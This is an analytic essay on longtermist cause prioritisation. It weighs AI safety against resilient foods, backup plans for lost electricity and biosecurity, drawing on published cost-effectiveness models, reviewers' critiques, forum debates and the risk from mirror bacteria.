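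Even on the survey's figure, AI safety has to remove only 0.2% of the AI risk. Under the assumptions of one AI safety model, the field will spend about $3 billion in all, and doubling its work would avert about 3% of the bad outcomes. Another $250 billion would be more than six doublings, which on a logarithmic curve would avert about 19% of the bad outcomes, nearly 100 times the required cut. Even at the model's most pessimistic estimate of 0.1% per doubling, the programme would achieve three times the required cut. The curve is not reliable over six doublings, but the margin leaves plenty of room for error.

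On these figures, a donor worried about extinction should not move money from AI safety to general health systems. This conclusion doesn't cover the cheaper, narrower biosecurity work that Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggested. They pointed to the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. It had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a 2017 budget of about $77 million. They also favoured contingency plans for the worst pandemics and diagnostic tools that can detect new pathogens. Snyder-Beattie later drew up a plan based on defences against the worst pathogens, which is relevant to Ajeya Cotra's 2025 advice.

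### The case for resilient foods

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) directly compares AI safety with resilient foods, which people can produce even when sunlight is blocked. Examples include mushrooms, sugar from plant fibre, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and seaweed that tolerates dim and cold conditions. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for five to ten years, and the world stores enough food for about half a year. By one estimate, about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would starve.

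The paper discloses that three of its four authors had ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches resilient foods and would be an obvious recipient of the money.

The model has a part for food and a part for AI, and the food part has two sets of inputs. David Denkenberger chose one set, partly from a survey of researchers on catastrophic risk. Anders Sandberg, a co-author at the Future of Humanity Institute, chose the other. Each range below runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

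| Food input | Survey version | Sandberg version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in that war | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share of that loss the preparation prevents | 3–90% | 10–50% |
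| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in food production | 1–8% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Share of long-term potential lost in that shortfall | 0.03–40% | 0.001–0.1% |

Multiplying rough averages shows how the food part of the model works. In the Sandberg version, the chance of nuclear war is about 0.5% a year, which adds up to about 37% over 75 years. Such a war destroys 7% of humanity's long-term potential on average, and preparation prevents 20% of that loss, so a $40 million programme saves about 0.5% of that potential. In the survey version, an $80 million programme saves about 1.5% by preparing for nuclear war and another 2.3% by preparing for smaller food shortfalls, which respondents thought could do lasting damage by causing instability or a larger war. In the Sandberg version, preparing for those smaller shortfalls saves about a hundredth as much as preparing for nuclear war.

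### The AI side of the model

Both versions use the same AI part. It adapts unpublished work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, and models the effect of one new researcher in four steps.

1. The risk from AI averages about 5.4%. Two-thirds of the weight goes to a calculation that multiplies total existential risk over the next century, 16% on average, by AI's share of it, 26%. The other third goes to a direct estimate of 8%.
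2. The field will have about 500 researchers when dangerous AI arrives (the range is 90 to 1,000), and doubling their total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes (0.1% to 10%). Each of the extra 500 would therefore avert 0.006% on average. On a logarithmic curve the first of them does about 1.4 times as much as the average.
3. Each recruit eventually brings the field to 2.3 extra researchers, counting the recruit (0.75 to 5).
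4. A researcher costs $6 million over a career ($3 million to $10 million).

Together, the averages imply that $6 million spent on AI safety removes about one hundred-thousandth of existential risk. Five hundred researchers at $6 million each come to $3 billion, and the model estimates the effect of one more dollar after AI safety has received that much. For resilient foods, the starting point is under $1 million, most of it volunteers' time.

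Because nearly every input is uncertain, Denkenberger and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates what a dollar achieves in each field, and repeats this 32,000 times. Their "confidence" that resilient foods are more cost-effective than AI safety is the share of runs with that result.

| Dollar for resilient foods | Survey version: advantage over AI safety | Confidence | Sandberg version: advantage over AI safety | Confidence |
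|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| The average of the first $100 million | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

The Sandberg version gives smaller advantages but higher confidence because its ranges are narrower. In the survey version, a few runs with very large benefits raise the average, so the authors considered the confidence figures more robust than the ratios.

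### The shape of the curve and the price of the programme

In 2023 The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of the paper, with overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Alex Bates (2023) gave the lowest rating in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*. Bates, who had worked in cost-effectiveness analysis for ten years, thought the subject was extremely important but had serious doubts about the numbers.

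One doubt concerned the assumption that returns to spending are logarithmic, which implies that the dollar after the first million achieves 100 times as much as the dollar after the first hundred million. Most of the difference between the 400-fold and the sixfold advantage comes from applying this assumption at the very start of a field, where Cotton-Barratt expected it to fail. Bates argued that the programme looked more like an invention, which is worth nothing until it is fully funded, so the next dollar would achieve nothing by itself.

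Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues replied in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023) that the programme consists of separate pieces of research, planning and piloting, and that some of the early research is cheap and raises the chance that the rest succeeds. This is a fair reply, because telling heads of government that such foods exist costs very little and could help even if nobody ever builds a pilot plant. Emergency food would also still beat AI safety if returns diminished more gradually. If returns follow a square root and the average advantage stays at 20, the next dollar for emergency food does about 110 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety, and the 100 millionth about 11 times as much.

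The cost estimate is a weaker point. Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The sum seemed to leave out raw materials and the cost of spreading the knowledge, and the model assumed that distribution networks would survive the war. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the same protection costs ten times as much, the average advantage over AI safety falls from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 in the survey version and disappears in the Sandberg version.

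Bates also asked why companies would not develop these foods themselves. The model assumes that resilient foods would help poor people when a 10% shortfall pushes up ordinary food prices. If so, a company could make these foods cheaply and sell them at a profit, and a donation might only replace private investment. The paper answers that existing makers of bacterial protein and plant-fibre sugar do not plan for global catastrophes. Bates's objection weakens the survey version more, because about half of that version's benefit comes from these smaller shortfalls.

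Bates was also worried by the lack of a discount rate, but it matters less here than it did for Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Resilient foods and AI safety both protect the same long future, so discounting that future lowers the value of both. Denkenberger and colleagues also gave costs per life saved among people alive today. These were $0.20 to $400 for preparing for 10% shortfalls, $16 to $12,000 for AI safety, and $900 to $7,000 for the global health charities that GiveWell assesses.

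### Whose opinions the model contains

The survey behind Denkenberger's version went to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. Respondents estimated how much resilient foods would mitigate a catastrophe, a question that presupposes the foods would help. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that all this probably biased the results in favour of resilient foods.

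Bates described the Sandberg version as a survey with one respondent, who was also an author, which casts doubt on its value as an independent check. According to the reply, Sandberg did not see the survey version's inputs before choosing his own. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who gave the rating of 65, was less concerned about the authors' ties. He thought that the people able to do such an analysis would usually have a stake in it, and that disclosure was enough. Janzwood disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had sat on his doctoral committee.

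A better check is to use figures from someone unconnected to the project. In the Sandberg version, a 0.5% yearly chance of war multiplied by a 7% loss of potential comes to about 3.5% of humanity's potential per century. Ord estimated the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% per century, 35 times lower. With his figure, the next dollar spent on resilient foods does about three times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, rather than 100 times as much, and the 100 millionth dollar does about a ninth as much. The survey version implies a loss of more than 20% per century from nuclear war alone, over 200 times Ord's figure. Some of the gap is justified, because Denkenberger and colleagues also count lesser harms, such as worse values among the survivors, but it is still very large for an input on which the whole result depends.

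The AI part departs from Ord in the same direction. Its average for total existential risk, 16%, matches his, but AI makes up only about a quarter of that total, compared with about three-fifths of Ord's (10%). In the Sandberg version, if Ord's figure for AI is used as well, the next dollar spent on resilient foods is only about 1.5 times as cost-effective as the next dollar spent on AI safety.

### What the sensitivity tests covered

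Denkenberger and colleagues tested their result by setting the most important inputs for emergency food to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety became more cost-effective. In the survey version, this took three changes at once: a chance of nuclear war of about 1 in 21,000 a year, a 10% food shortfall that reduced humanity's potential by only 0.005%, and preparation that prevented only 3% of the damage from nuclear war. The Sandberg version took five such changes. The authors called the result robust on this basis.

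The tests reversed only the claim about the next dollar, where resilient foods are 100 or 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety. At the 100 millionth dollar the advantage is four or six times, and an error of that size in one input is enough to erase it. Bates pointed out that the tests also assume each input's true value lies within its range. If a single value lies well outside its range, that alone can change the result.

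More important for a comparison with AI safety, nobody varied the AI inputs, because the Oxford Prioritisation Project had already examined their uncertainty. Yet the estimated effect of doubling AI safety work ranges 100-fold, from 0.1% to 10%. For a donor who believes 10% rather than 3%, every advantage in the results table shrinks by a factor of more than three.

A simulation's results also cannot account for uncertainty about the model's own structure. The model treats nuclear war and AI catastrophe as independent, although a nuclear war could destroy the factories that make AI chips, and AI systems in military command could make war more likely. Anca Hanea, a risk-modelling specialist who gave the rating of 80, asked about this and about the lack of tests on the model's structure. The authors replied that such interactions were real but beyond the paper's scope. They had already written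 that structural uncertainty "significantly reduces our overall confidence". Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is uninformative, and who would put the probability at 50% without it, should lower 84% to 67% and 98% to 74%.

### Whether beating AI safety means beating everything else

Denkenberger and colleagues chose AI safety as the comparison because people who work on existential risk generally rank it first. They reasoned that resilient foods "could be the highest priority" if they were more cost-effective than AI safety.

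This step confuses the importance of a problem with the value of the next dollar spent on it. People rank AI safety first mainly because they think the problem is the largest, and in the model AI safety will already have received $3 billion. Anything that beat AI safety would also beat the other causes if donors had spread their money so that the next dollar did equal good everywhere, but an advantage of 100 or 400 times is strong evidence that they have not.

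*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, is a counterexample from nearly the same team. It used a similar AI safety model to assess preparations for a world without electric power. The loss could result from a solar storm, a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a cyberattack, or a pandemic bad enough to keep people away from work. Protecting the American grid against solar storms and high-altitude explosions would cost roughly $20 billion. The paper instead proposes cheap backup plans, such as a shortwave radio network, crops that need no factory-made fertiliser, and animal-drawn carts.

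In both versions of the model, the next dollar spent on backup plans for lost electricity was more cost-effective than one spent on AI safety, with about 99% confidence. For the 30 millionth dollar, confidence was about 88% in the version that used a poll of effective altruists and about 50% in the version with Sandberg's inputs. Reversing the result for the next dollar took four to seven pessimistic inputs at once. Resilient foods and backup plans for lost electricity cannot both be the highest priority, so beating AI safety is not enough to show that a cause ranks first. In the same paper, Denkenberger and colleagues call AI safety "more important" and say it should receive more money in total. Their argument is the usual opportunity-cost one, which does not require a claim about the best cause overall.

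Biosecurity could be another counterexample. The resilient foods paper notes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's earlier estimate for biosecurity was much less favourable than its own estimates for AI safety and food, though it adds that the earlier estimate was very conservative. That estimate averaged over $250 billion of spending on general health systems, so it is a poor guide to what the next dollar would do in a small project. In the AI part of the model, removing a five-thousandth of existential risk takes about 19 researchers, or $114 million. Anyone who could cut a 2% pandemic risk by a hundredth for less than that would beat AI safety. The same money would fund the Biological Weapons Convention's three-person support unit for more than a century, so a second unit of that size would have to lower the pandemic risk by only a hundredth. Whether it would is a guess, but the idea isn't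 absurd. Matching resilient foods would be much harder, because at the median given in the authors' reply, the same cut would have to cost about $1 million.

Bates wanted Denkenberger and colleagues to compare resilient foods with doing nothing rather than with AI safety, arguing that a mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor enough case for AI safety. They replied by citing Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved for its last dollar of spending. Their model is more generous to AI safety than that, since even the 5th percentile of its AI safety estimate is $50 trillion per world saved. The model therefore doesn't favor food by making AI safety look unusually weak, and any exaggeration is probably in its estimates for food.

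Bates thought it "premature" to move money from AI safety to resilient foods because of this paper alone. The authors replied that they had never meant to encourage that. They said they wanted to attract new money for resilient foods, and had used AI safety for comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk. But a donor with a fixed budget still has to choose between the two, so for that donor the comparison is just as relevant, whatever the authors intended.

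### The AI inputs in 2026

The paper's AI inputs date from 2022, when its example of recent progress was GPT-3. Several now need replacing, and the updates would shift the comparison in different directions.

The model's estimate of the field's size is probably too low. AI companies and governments have since built safety teams, and a count that includes them could well exceed the model's 500 researchers, or even the 1,000 at the top of its range. Each additional researcher is less valuable in a larger field, which favours resilient foods. The paper also put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year and argued from this that resilient foods should receive more money than AI safety for the next few years. That comparison was awkward even in 2022, because the paper also mentions more than $1 billion in pledges.

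Faster AI progress mostly strengthens the case for AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues accepted that advanced AI would make resilient foods useful for less time, because it would either destroy humanity or provide far better technology for surviving a famine. A donor who expects such AI within ten years therefore cannot count all 75 years of benefit in the Sandberg version. Hiring a safety researcher for ten years also costs less than hiring one for a whole career, unless competition has pushed up salaries. But that researcher would have less time to draw others into the field.

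Whether to raise or lower the model's 5.4% estimate of AI risk depends on the donor. Someone who thinks the risk is higher should raise it, which favours AI safety, while the typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament would have lowered it. It is not obvious whether to raise or lower the estimate of what doubling AI safety work would achieve, although this input matters as much as any other.

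The table applies invented updates to the Sandberg version, to show their sizes.

| Input | 2022 average | Invented update | Effect on resilient foods' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers when dangerous AI arrives | 500 | 5,000 | Multiplied by 10 |
| Eventual researchers per recruit | 2.3 | 1 | Multiplied by 2.3 |
| Risk from AI | 5.4% | 10% | Divided by 1.8 |
| Years for which resilient foods stay useful | 75 | 10 | Divided by 7.5 |
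| Cost of a researcher | $6 million | $3 million | Divided by 2 |

Together, the five adjustments multiply the advantage of resilient foods by about 0.8, so the next dollar for resilient foods would still do roughly 80 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety, and the 100 millionth about three times as much. A donor who accepts the shorter timeline but thinks the field will stay at 500 people has to divide the advantage by another ten. The next dollar for resilient foods would then do about eight times as much good as a dollar for AI safety, but the 100 millionth would do less.

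## The 2022 case that longtermists should work on AI

Denkenberger and colleagues compared how much good the next dollar would do in AI safety and in emergency food. Siméon Campos thought longtermists hardly needed this comparison, because no other cause comes close to AI. He argued this in *Longtermists Should Work on AI* (August 2022), which Amber Dawn Ace wrote up from his ideas. When a reader asked what share of longtermists should work on AI if personal preferences didn't matter, Campos answered at least 95%, and probably nearer 99%.

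Campos put his confidence at over 75% and expected most disagreement to be about how dangerous pandemics are. His advice was for people who put impact above everything else. He didn't object to people staying in another field for personal reasons, as long as they didn't persuade themselves that it was also the most useful one.

The argument assumes that longtermists want humanity to survive and want whatever is good about its future to start growing early and fast. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could kill everyone if its goals conflict with ours. If it shares our goals, it could create enormous wealth and help humanity spread through space. Campos concluded that AI will probably turn out either extremely good or extremely bad, and that no other cause has both an upside and a downside as large.

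The possible gains from AI support this argument less than they seem to, because stopping a pandemic that would have killed everyone saves the same future, including any good AI might bring to it. Tom Shlomi noted in the comments that people who die before advanced AI arrives never get to build it. AI work has an added benefit only where it makes a surviving future better, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to rule everyone else. Campos also put survival first, telling Shlomi that avoiding death from AI matters more than whether AI arrives soon or in a hundred years.

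### Spreading people across causes

Campos accepted that a portfolio makes sense when causes are comparable or when returns diminish. He thought that AI had no comparable rival, and that AI work would stay well ahead of other causes even after diminishing returns. He pointed out that donors who think the Against Malaria Foundation is the best charity don't hedge by also giving to a worse one.

The malaria example works for a single donor, whose gift is too small to change what the charity's next dollar achieves. A movement deciding where thousands of people should work is different, because moving that many people changes what the next one can achieve. Under the logarithmic model, AI safety should have 95% of the people in the two fields only if its risk times its tractability is 19 times that of pandemics. With Ord's risk estimates and equal tractability, it should have 75%. Campos's argument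 therefore requires the risk from pandemics to be far below Ord's 1 in 30, and he did say that Ord vastly overestimated it.

Gideon Futerman, another commenter, complained that the essay dealt only with importance. He wrote that if an AI catastrophe were 100 times as likely as a biological one but 10,000 times harder to reduce, longtermists should work on biology. Thomas Kwa replied that such gaps are rare, as the tractability essay had concluded. Futerman's hypothetical gap is 100 times wider than that essay's usual range, so his numerical example is weak. His point about certainty is stronger. Each extra assumption, whether about tractability, recovery or what counts as an existential risk, gives Campos another way to be wrong, and a 95% share leaves little room for error.

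A reader named Raphaël S doubted that AI safety needed more recruits. He thought plenty of people already wanted to move into the field, but it lacked jobs and projects for them. Campos answered that a movement convinced of AI's importance would try harder to create projects. That may be true, but any such projects would come later, and someone choosing a job has to consider what is open now.

### Whether a biologist should work on AI

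Campos expected that poor personal fit would rarely justify working on something else, because AI work needs so many kinds of people. His examples included community builders, executive assistants, political operators, novelists and people who earn a lot and give it away. He thought even most longtermists with a background in biology should work on AI, perhaps by studying evolution for clues about how training shapes an AI system.

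Stefan Schubert objected to calling all of this AI work. Earning money or designing an organisation's website can help with AI risk, but neither has any special connection to AI. Campos agreed and said he had meant that people should judge their effect on the long-term future by their effect on AI.

Schubert's correction matters more than Campos allowed, since most of these skills are just as useful against pandemics. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that he was looking for grantmakers and for someone to run a non-profit that makes and distributes protective masks. A good manager could run that non-profit or do an AI job. The wide range of AI jobs shows that nearly anyone can contribute to AI safety, but it doesn't show that they would contribute more there than by working on pandemics.

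Shlomi thought someone very well suited to nuclear policy could reduce more existential risk in that field than by working directly on AI, even though a nuclear war before advanced AI was unlikely. Campos replied that this would be true if there were other existential risks, but that AI was the only literal one.

His view of fit therefore depends on his view of extinction. With the 4.5-to-1 staffing ratio from Todd's presentation, Ord's figures favour biosecurity even for an average recruit, so a biologist has no reason to leave. If AI risk is 100 times larger than pandemic risk, the biologist should stay only if they are at least 22 times as productive in biosecurity as in AI safety, which very few people are.

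### Catastrophes that leave survivors

A disaster can matter to the long-term future without killing everyone. Shlomi argued that a large nuclear war or pandemic would change whether, when and how people build advanced AI. Matt Sharp, another reader, argued that AI could also affect the risk of nuclear war. A nuclear-armed state might attack first if it believed a rival was about to deploy advanced AI, so nuclear policy is partly AI policy. Campos agreed that the two were connected but doubted that many people looking for the best way to influence AI would end up in nuclear policy.

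This reply is reasonable for someone choosing a career from scratch, but weaker for someone who already has expertise in nuclear weapons or pandemics. It is also hard to tell whether a catastrophe would make AI safer or more dangerous. A pandemic that set technology back by decades might give safety researchers more time, or it might leave poorer and more suspicious governments racing each other. By Campos's reasoning, the delay itself does little harm, so the harm to the long-term future depends on the state of the world when work resumes.

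Recovery is the larger uncertainty. Campos thought permanent collapse unlikely because people are adaptable, the ruins would contain huge stocks of material, and history probably didn't follow the only possible route to an advanced civilisation. Futerman answered that people might not rebuild even if they could. A long period of poverty might also leave survivors with worse values, or expose them to a second disaster. Another reader, Arepo, noted that Luisa Rodriguez's research on collapse, which Campos relied on, concerns whether the survivors would die out within decades. They might avoid that and still never regain the future longtermists hope for.

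No industrial civilisation has lost nine-tenths of its population everywhere at once, so history is little help. Snyder-Beattie compares civilisation to a bicycle, which needs momentum to stay upright.

### Checking the 5% threshold

Arepo supposed that civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering fully from a collapse, so that each collapse counts as a tenth of an existential catastrophe. Campos combined this with Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI and replied that, even if the two causes were otherwise equal, pandemics would need more than a 5% chance of causing collapse this century before his 95% share became wrong.

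The figure is correct if returns are logarithmic. If the chance of collapse is 5% and a tenth of collapses are permanent, the existential risk from collapse is 0.5%. Dividing people in proportion to that risk and the 10% risk from AI puts just over 95% of them in AI safety. The share would be exactly 95% if the chance of collapse were about 5.3%.

However, the 5% threshold requires diminishing returns, and Campos said he was assuming linear returns for the first few thousand people, which means that each new person does as much good as the last. With linear returns, everyone should work on the larger problem, so AI should get 100% of longtermists until pandemics carry an existential risk of 10%. If only one collapse in ten is permanent, their existential risk reaches 10% only when collapse is certain.

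The threshold is also a poor guide to where the next person should go. By Todd's ratio, biosecurity already had well over a 5% share. The next person would do more good in biosecurity than in AI only if pandemics carried more than 2.2% existential risk. The table gives the chance of collapse that each conclusion requires, assuming an AI risk of 10%, equal tractability, logarithmic returns and no pandemic that kills everyone outright.

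| Share of collapses that are permanent | Chance of collapse above which AI safety should have less than 95% | Chance of collapse above which the next person does more in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | None is high enough |
| 10% | 5.3% | 22% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 4.4% |

Campos's advice to the next longtermist is therefore much easier to defend than his 95% figure. A reader could put the chance of collapse at 10%, reject the 95% share, and still advise the next longtermist to work on AI safety.

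All these thresholds are proportional to the risk from AI, so they triple for someone who puts that risk at 30%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.38%, which lowers the 5.3% threshold to 0.2%. The lower threshold is a quarter of the 0.8% chance the same group gave to an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity. David Mears made a similar point in the comments, writing that someone can accept that advanced AI is possible and still put biology first, for example if they give biology a 10% chance of ending everything this century and AI 5%.

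### Whether a pathogen could kill everyone

If a pandemic can kill everyone, the chance of recovery no longer matters. Campos thought such a pandemic extremely unlikely. He assumed that humanity would need only about 1,000 survivors, or one person in eight million, to keep going. Even a pandemic that killed 99% of humanity, which he considered almost impossible, would leave over 70 million people, and he noted that nobody has ever killed 70 million people.

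*Decomposing biological risks* sets out the same reasoning at greater length. It describes three routes to extinction: a pathogen kills nearly everyone at once, an organisation hunts down the survivors, or the survivors die out for other reasons. On each route, the pathogen would almost certainly have to spread for a long time before anyone noticed, because people who know about a disease can isolate themselves. The paper proposes metagenomic sequencing for travellers entering at least one large country, costing perhaps $1 billion a year. Protecting one country would be enough because only one has to survive to prevent extinction. A commenter replied that noticing a disease is not the same as stopping it, and that the countries best at detecting COVID-19 were not the best at suppressing it.

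In *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* (2021), Evan Murphy had already listed people a pandemic might miss. Governments and private owners have bunkers, submarine crews ("sardines" in sailors' slang) spend long periods under water, and there are between 100 and 200 uncontacted peoples. Murphy thought that at least a few hundred or thousand people would survive and rebuild over many generations. Unlike a virus, a hostile superintelligence could search for them. Murphy, who disclaimed any expertise in biology, concluded that biological risk deserved a lower priority.

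The argument is persuasive if the threat is a virus that spreads only between people and disappears with its hosts, but less so if it is a human enemy. A biomedical engineering student replied that anyone able to launch such an attack could prepare their own shelter, wait, and then "finish the job" with ordinary weapons. Submarine crews also have to come ashore, and a few hundred scattered people, many of them soldiers or sailors, might not be able to raise children and grow food.

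Snyder-Beattie mentioned two ways a disease could avoid burning out. It could spread unnoticed for a long time, as HIV did for more than half a century before doctors identified it, or it could persist in the environment, like the fungal infections that have driven some frog species extinct. Murphy's survivors are safe from the first kind of disease if they are isolated before it reaches them, but the second kind could still be present when they come out.

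Murphy had also wondered whether an attack on the food supply could kill the initial survivors. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, Snyder-Beattie attributes less than 5% of existential biological risk to attacks on agriculture, because crop diseases tend to spread slowly and crops are diverse. He cites a 132-page report in which his colleague Adin Richards argues that existing methods of making food from natural gas could feed hundreds of millions of people even if every crop vanished.

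Snyder-Beattie has moved some way towards Campos and Murphy on the main question. He now thinks that biological threats are unlikely to kill everyone directly, even in exotic cases, and that most of the existential risk comes through indirect routes. A virus could kill so many people that nobody can rebuild industry, or an AI system could use biological weapons to try to take over. He is still far from agreeing with Campos, who gave permanent collapse very little weight. The AI takeover route also means that part of what people call biological risk depends on AI.

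David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, said in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that he doesn't think existential risk is very high and that longtermists rely on claims with too little evidence. Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics is open to this criticism, because it is a rounded judgement about a catastrophe unlike any past event. Thorstad still favours preventing pandemics, and credits effective altruists with warning about them before COVID-19. But he says that if pandemics don't threaten humanity's whole future, preventing them may be less valuable than preventing malaria.

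Campos can't use this scepticism to rank AI first, because Thorstad thinks the focus on existential risk from AI has been a mistake too, and lowering the estimates of both risks doesn't show which is larger. In his view, the focus on AI has also made it harder to regulate present harms such as fraud and deepfake pornography.

### Mirror bacteria

A reader, MathiasKB, argued that Campos trusted his models too much. MathiasKB agreed that other catastrophes could not become existential as easily as AI could, but thought the biggest influence on the future would probably be something missing from everyone's models. Campos found this too general to be useful and asked for a concrete example that would change his conclusion.

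Mirror bacteria are a candidate, at least for the biological part. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, though several laboratories hoped to, and the US National Science Foundation gave about $4 million to explore the idea. In December 2024, a group of scientists publicly warned against creating them.

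Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or break down a mirror bacterium. Since most species' molecules share the same handedness, it could infect many animals and plants as well as people. Snyder-Beattie expects it would be scarce but present nearly everywhere, including in soil and dust. People would live as if they had no immune system. Antibiotics would not solve the problem, because everyone might have to take them every day for life, and he estimates that the entire US supply would cover about a tenth of the population.

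Campos's 2022 reasoning did not cover mirror bacteria. He thought he was most likely to be wrong if the minimum viable population exceeded 1% of humanity or if collapse was usually permanent. Mirror bacteria could cause extinction even if neither were true. They would also not have to spread in secret, which *Decomposing biological risks* describes as nearly essential, because discovering them would not remove them from the soil. An uncontacted tribe would have no protection, and people in a bunker might never be able to leave it safely.

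The likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. If someone released mirror bacteria tomorrow, Snyder-Beattie would put the chance of catastrophe above 10% but not above 80%. The bacteria could use few of the nutrients around them and would adapt slowly to new surroundings, so they might do poorly outside a host. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* stresses that the scientists' technical report covers only mirror bacteria that feed on existing organic matter. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, because a virus needs its host's cells to reproduce and a mirror virus could not use cells of the opposite handedness.

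Since the warning, most of the scientists who once wanted to build mirror bacteria have joined the effort to prevent it. According to Snyder-Beattie, opinion in the field is now close to unanimous. Scientists still disagree about where research should stop, since most mirror molecules are harmless but some could make a complete organism easier to build. He worries that scientists will work right up to whatever limit is set, and that AI will later help someone else go past it. For now the cost is a barrier. Some scientists estimate that making a mirror bacterium would cost about $500 million, while Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, spent about $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons.

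Snyder-Beattie had put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1% to 2%. He thinks the scientists' change of mind cut this by a factor of two to four, and suggests 0.25% as the new figure, though his factors allow anything from 0.25% to 1%. If the risk from AI is 10%, Campos's 95% share no longer holds once existential risk from biology exceeds about 0.5%. The old estimate is above that threshold, and the new range includes values on both sides of it. None of these figures reaches the 2.2% needed to justify sending the next person to biosecurity under the 2022 staffing shares.

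Snyder-Beattie puts the risk to human survival from all biological threats together at 1% to 3%. He chose to work on them because he counts fewer than 100 people working full-time on the worst cases, and because he thinks the problem is at most ten times less important than AI. His own example is less favourable to biosecurity, because it uses a 30% risk from AI, which is 10 to 30 times higher. If biosecurity has 100 people and the two problems are equally tractable, the next person does more in biosecurity if AI safety already has more than 3,000 people, and more in AI safety if it has fewer than 1,000. Between those numbers, the answer depends on where in his range the biological risk falls.

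### What biosecurity researchers will not publish

When Shlomi insisted that a bioweapon could cause extinction, Campos asked for a scenario with a probability for each step. He expected the probabilities to multiply to a tiny number, and said that failing to produce a single scenario was a bad sign. Ben Stewart pointed out that writing one would probably create an information hazard, the same worry that kept pathogens out of the 2022 tournament's debates.

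Murphy suggested sharing scenarios privately with a few people. Campos thought even that was risky, because if each of ten people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 60%. He preferred to discuss overall probabilities and leave out the details. Murphy found it stifling to have nowhere to talk about the risks in detail.

Campos's caution is sensible, but it undermines his test. If nobody should write the scenario down, even in private, then the lack of a public one is weak evidence that no plausible one exists. AI researchers can publish detailed stories of an AI takeover and let critics attack each step, so a reader who compares AI with pandemics by the detail of the published scenarios will unfairly lean towards AI.

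Secrecy can also protect bad arguments. Snyder-Beattie writes that he knows of numerous cases where reassuring assumptions about pathogens proved false, but that he won't describe them publicly. Outsiders can't tell whether those cases are as alarming as he thinks. They can ask people who know the details for an overall estimate of the risk, but those people mostly chose the field because they were already worried. The 2022 tournament collected such estimates from only seven biorisk experts, who gave no written reasons.

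When readers can't inspect the evidence, a person's view carries more weight if it goes against their interests or earlier beliefs. When Murphy published his argument in 2021, Snyder-Beattie replied that AI was substantially more important than biology from a longtermist view, although he worked on biology himself. His later doubts about direct extinction came after years of access to material that most critics haven't seen. This gives readers some reason to follow him in lowering their estimate of the chance that a pathogen kills everyone, and less reason to dismiss the possibility, as Campos does.

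Mirror bacteria were an exception to the usual secrecy. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, Snyder-Beattie says that publicising a danger so that scientists can avoid it is usually not worth the risk, because well-meaning researchers are unlikely to create a doomsday weapon by accident. Creating mirror bacteria is the only project he has heard of that could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending harm. The scientists working towards it had to know why they should stop, so the case had to be made publicly, where sceptics could answer it.

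## Ajeya Cotra's 2025 advice to move from AI safety to biosecurity

Campos wanted nearly every longtermist to work on AI, including most of those with biology backgrounds. Three years later, on 2 October 2025, Ajeya Cotra advised some people already working on AI to move to biosecurity. She worked on AI herself at Open Philanthropy and estimated the existential risk from AI at about 20–30%, compared with about 1–3% from biology.

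Cotra's advice was for "generalist EAs", meaning effective altruists who are good at operations, analysis, writing or getting things done. She thought a number of them should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. Biology seemed to her far more neglected, with plenty of straightforward practical work "that could take a big bite out of the problem". She found such work much rarer in AI, especially outside technical safety research.

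Cotra thought moving to biosecurity would suit people who couldn't tell whether their AI work was important, or even whether it did more good than harm. She thought it would also suit engineers, physicists, materials scientists, and anyone who wanted technical problems with quick feedback but was a poor fit for machine-learning research. A biology background would help, though less than readers might assume.

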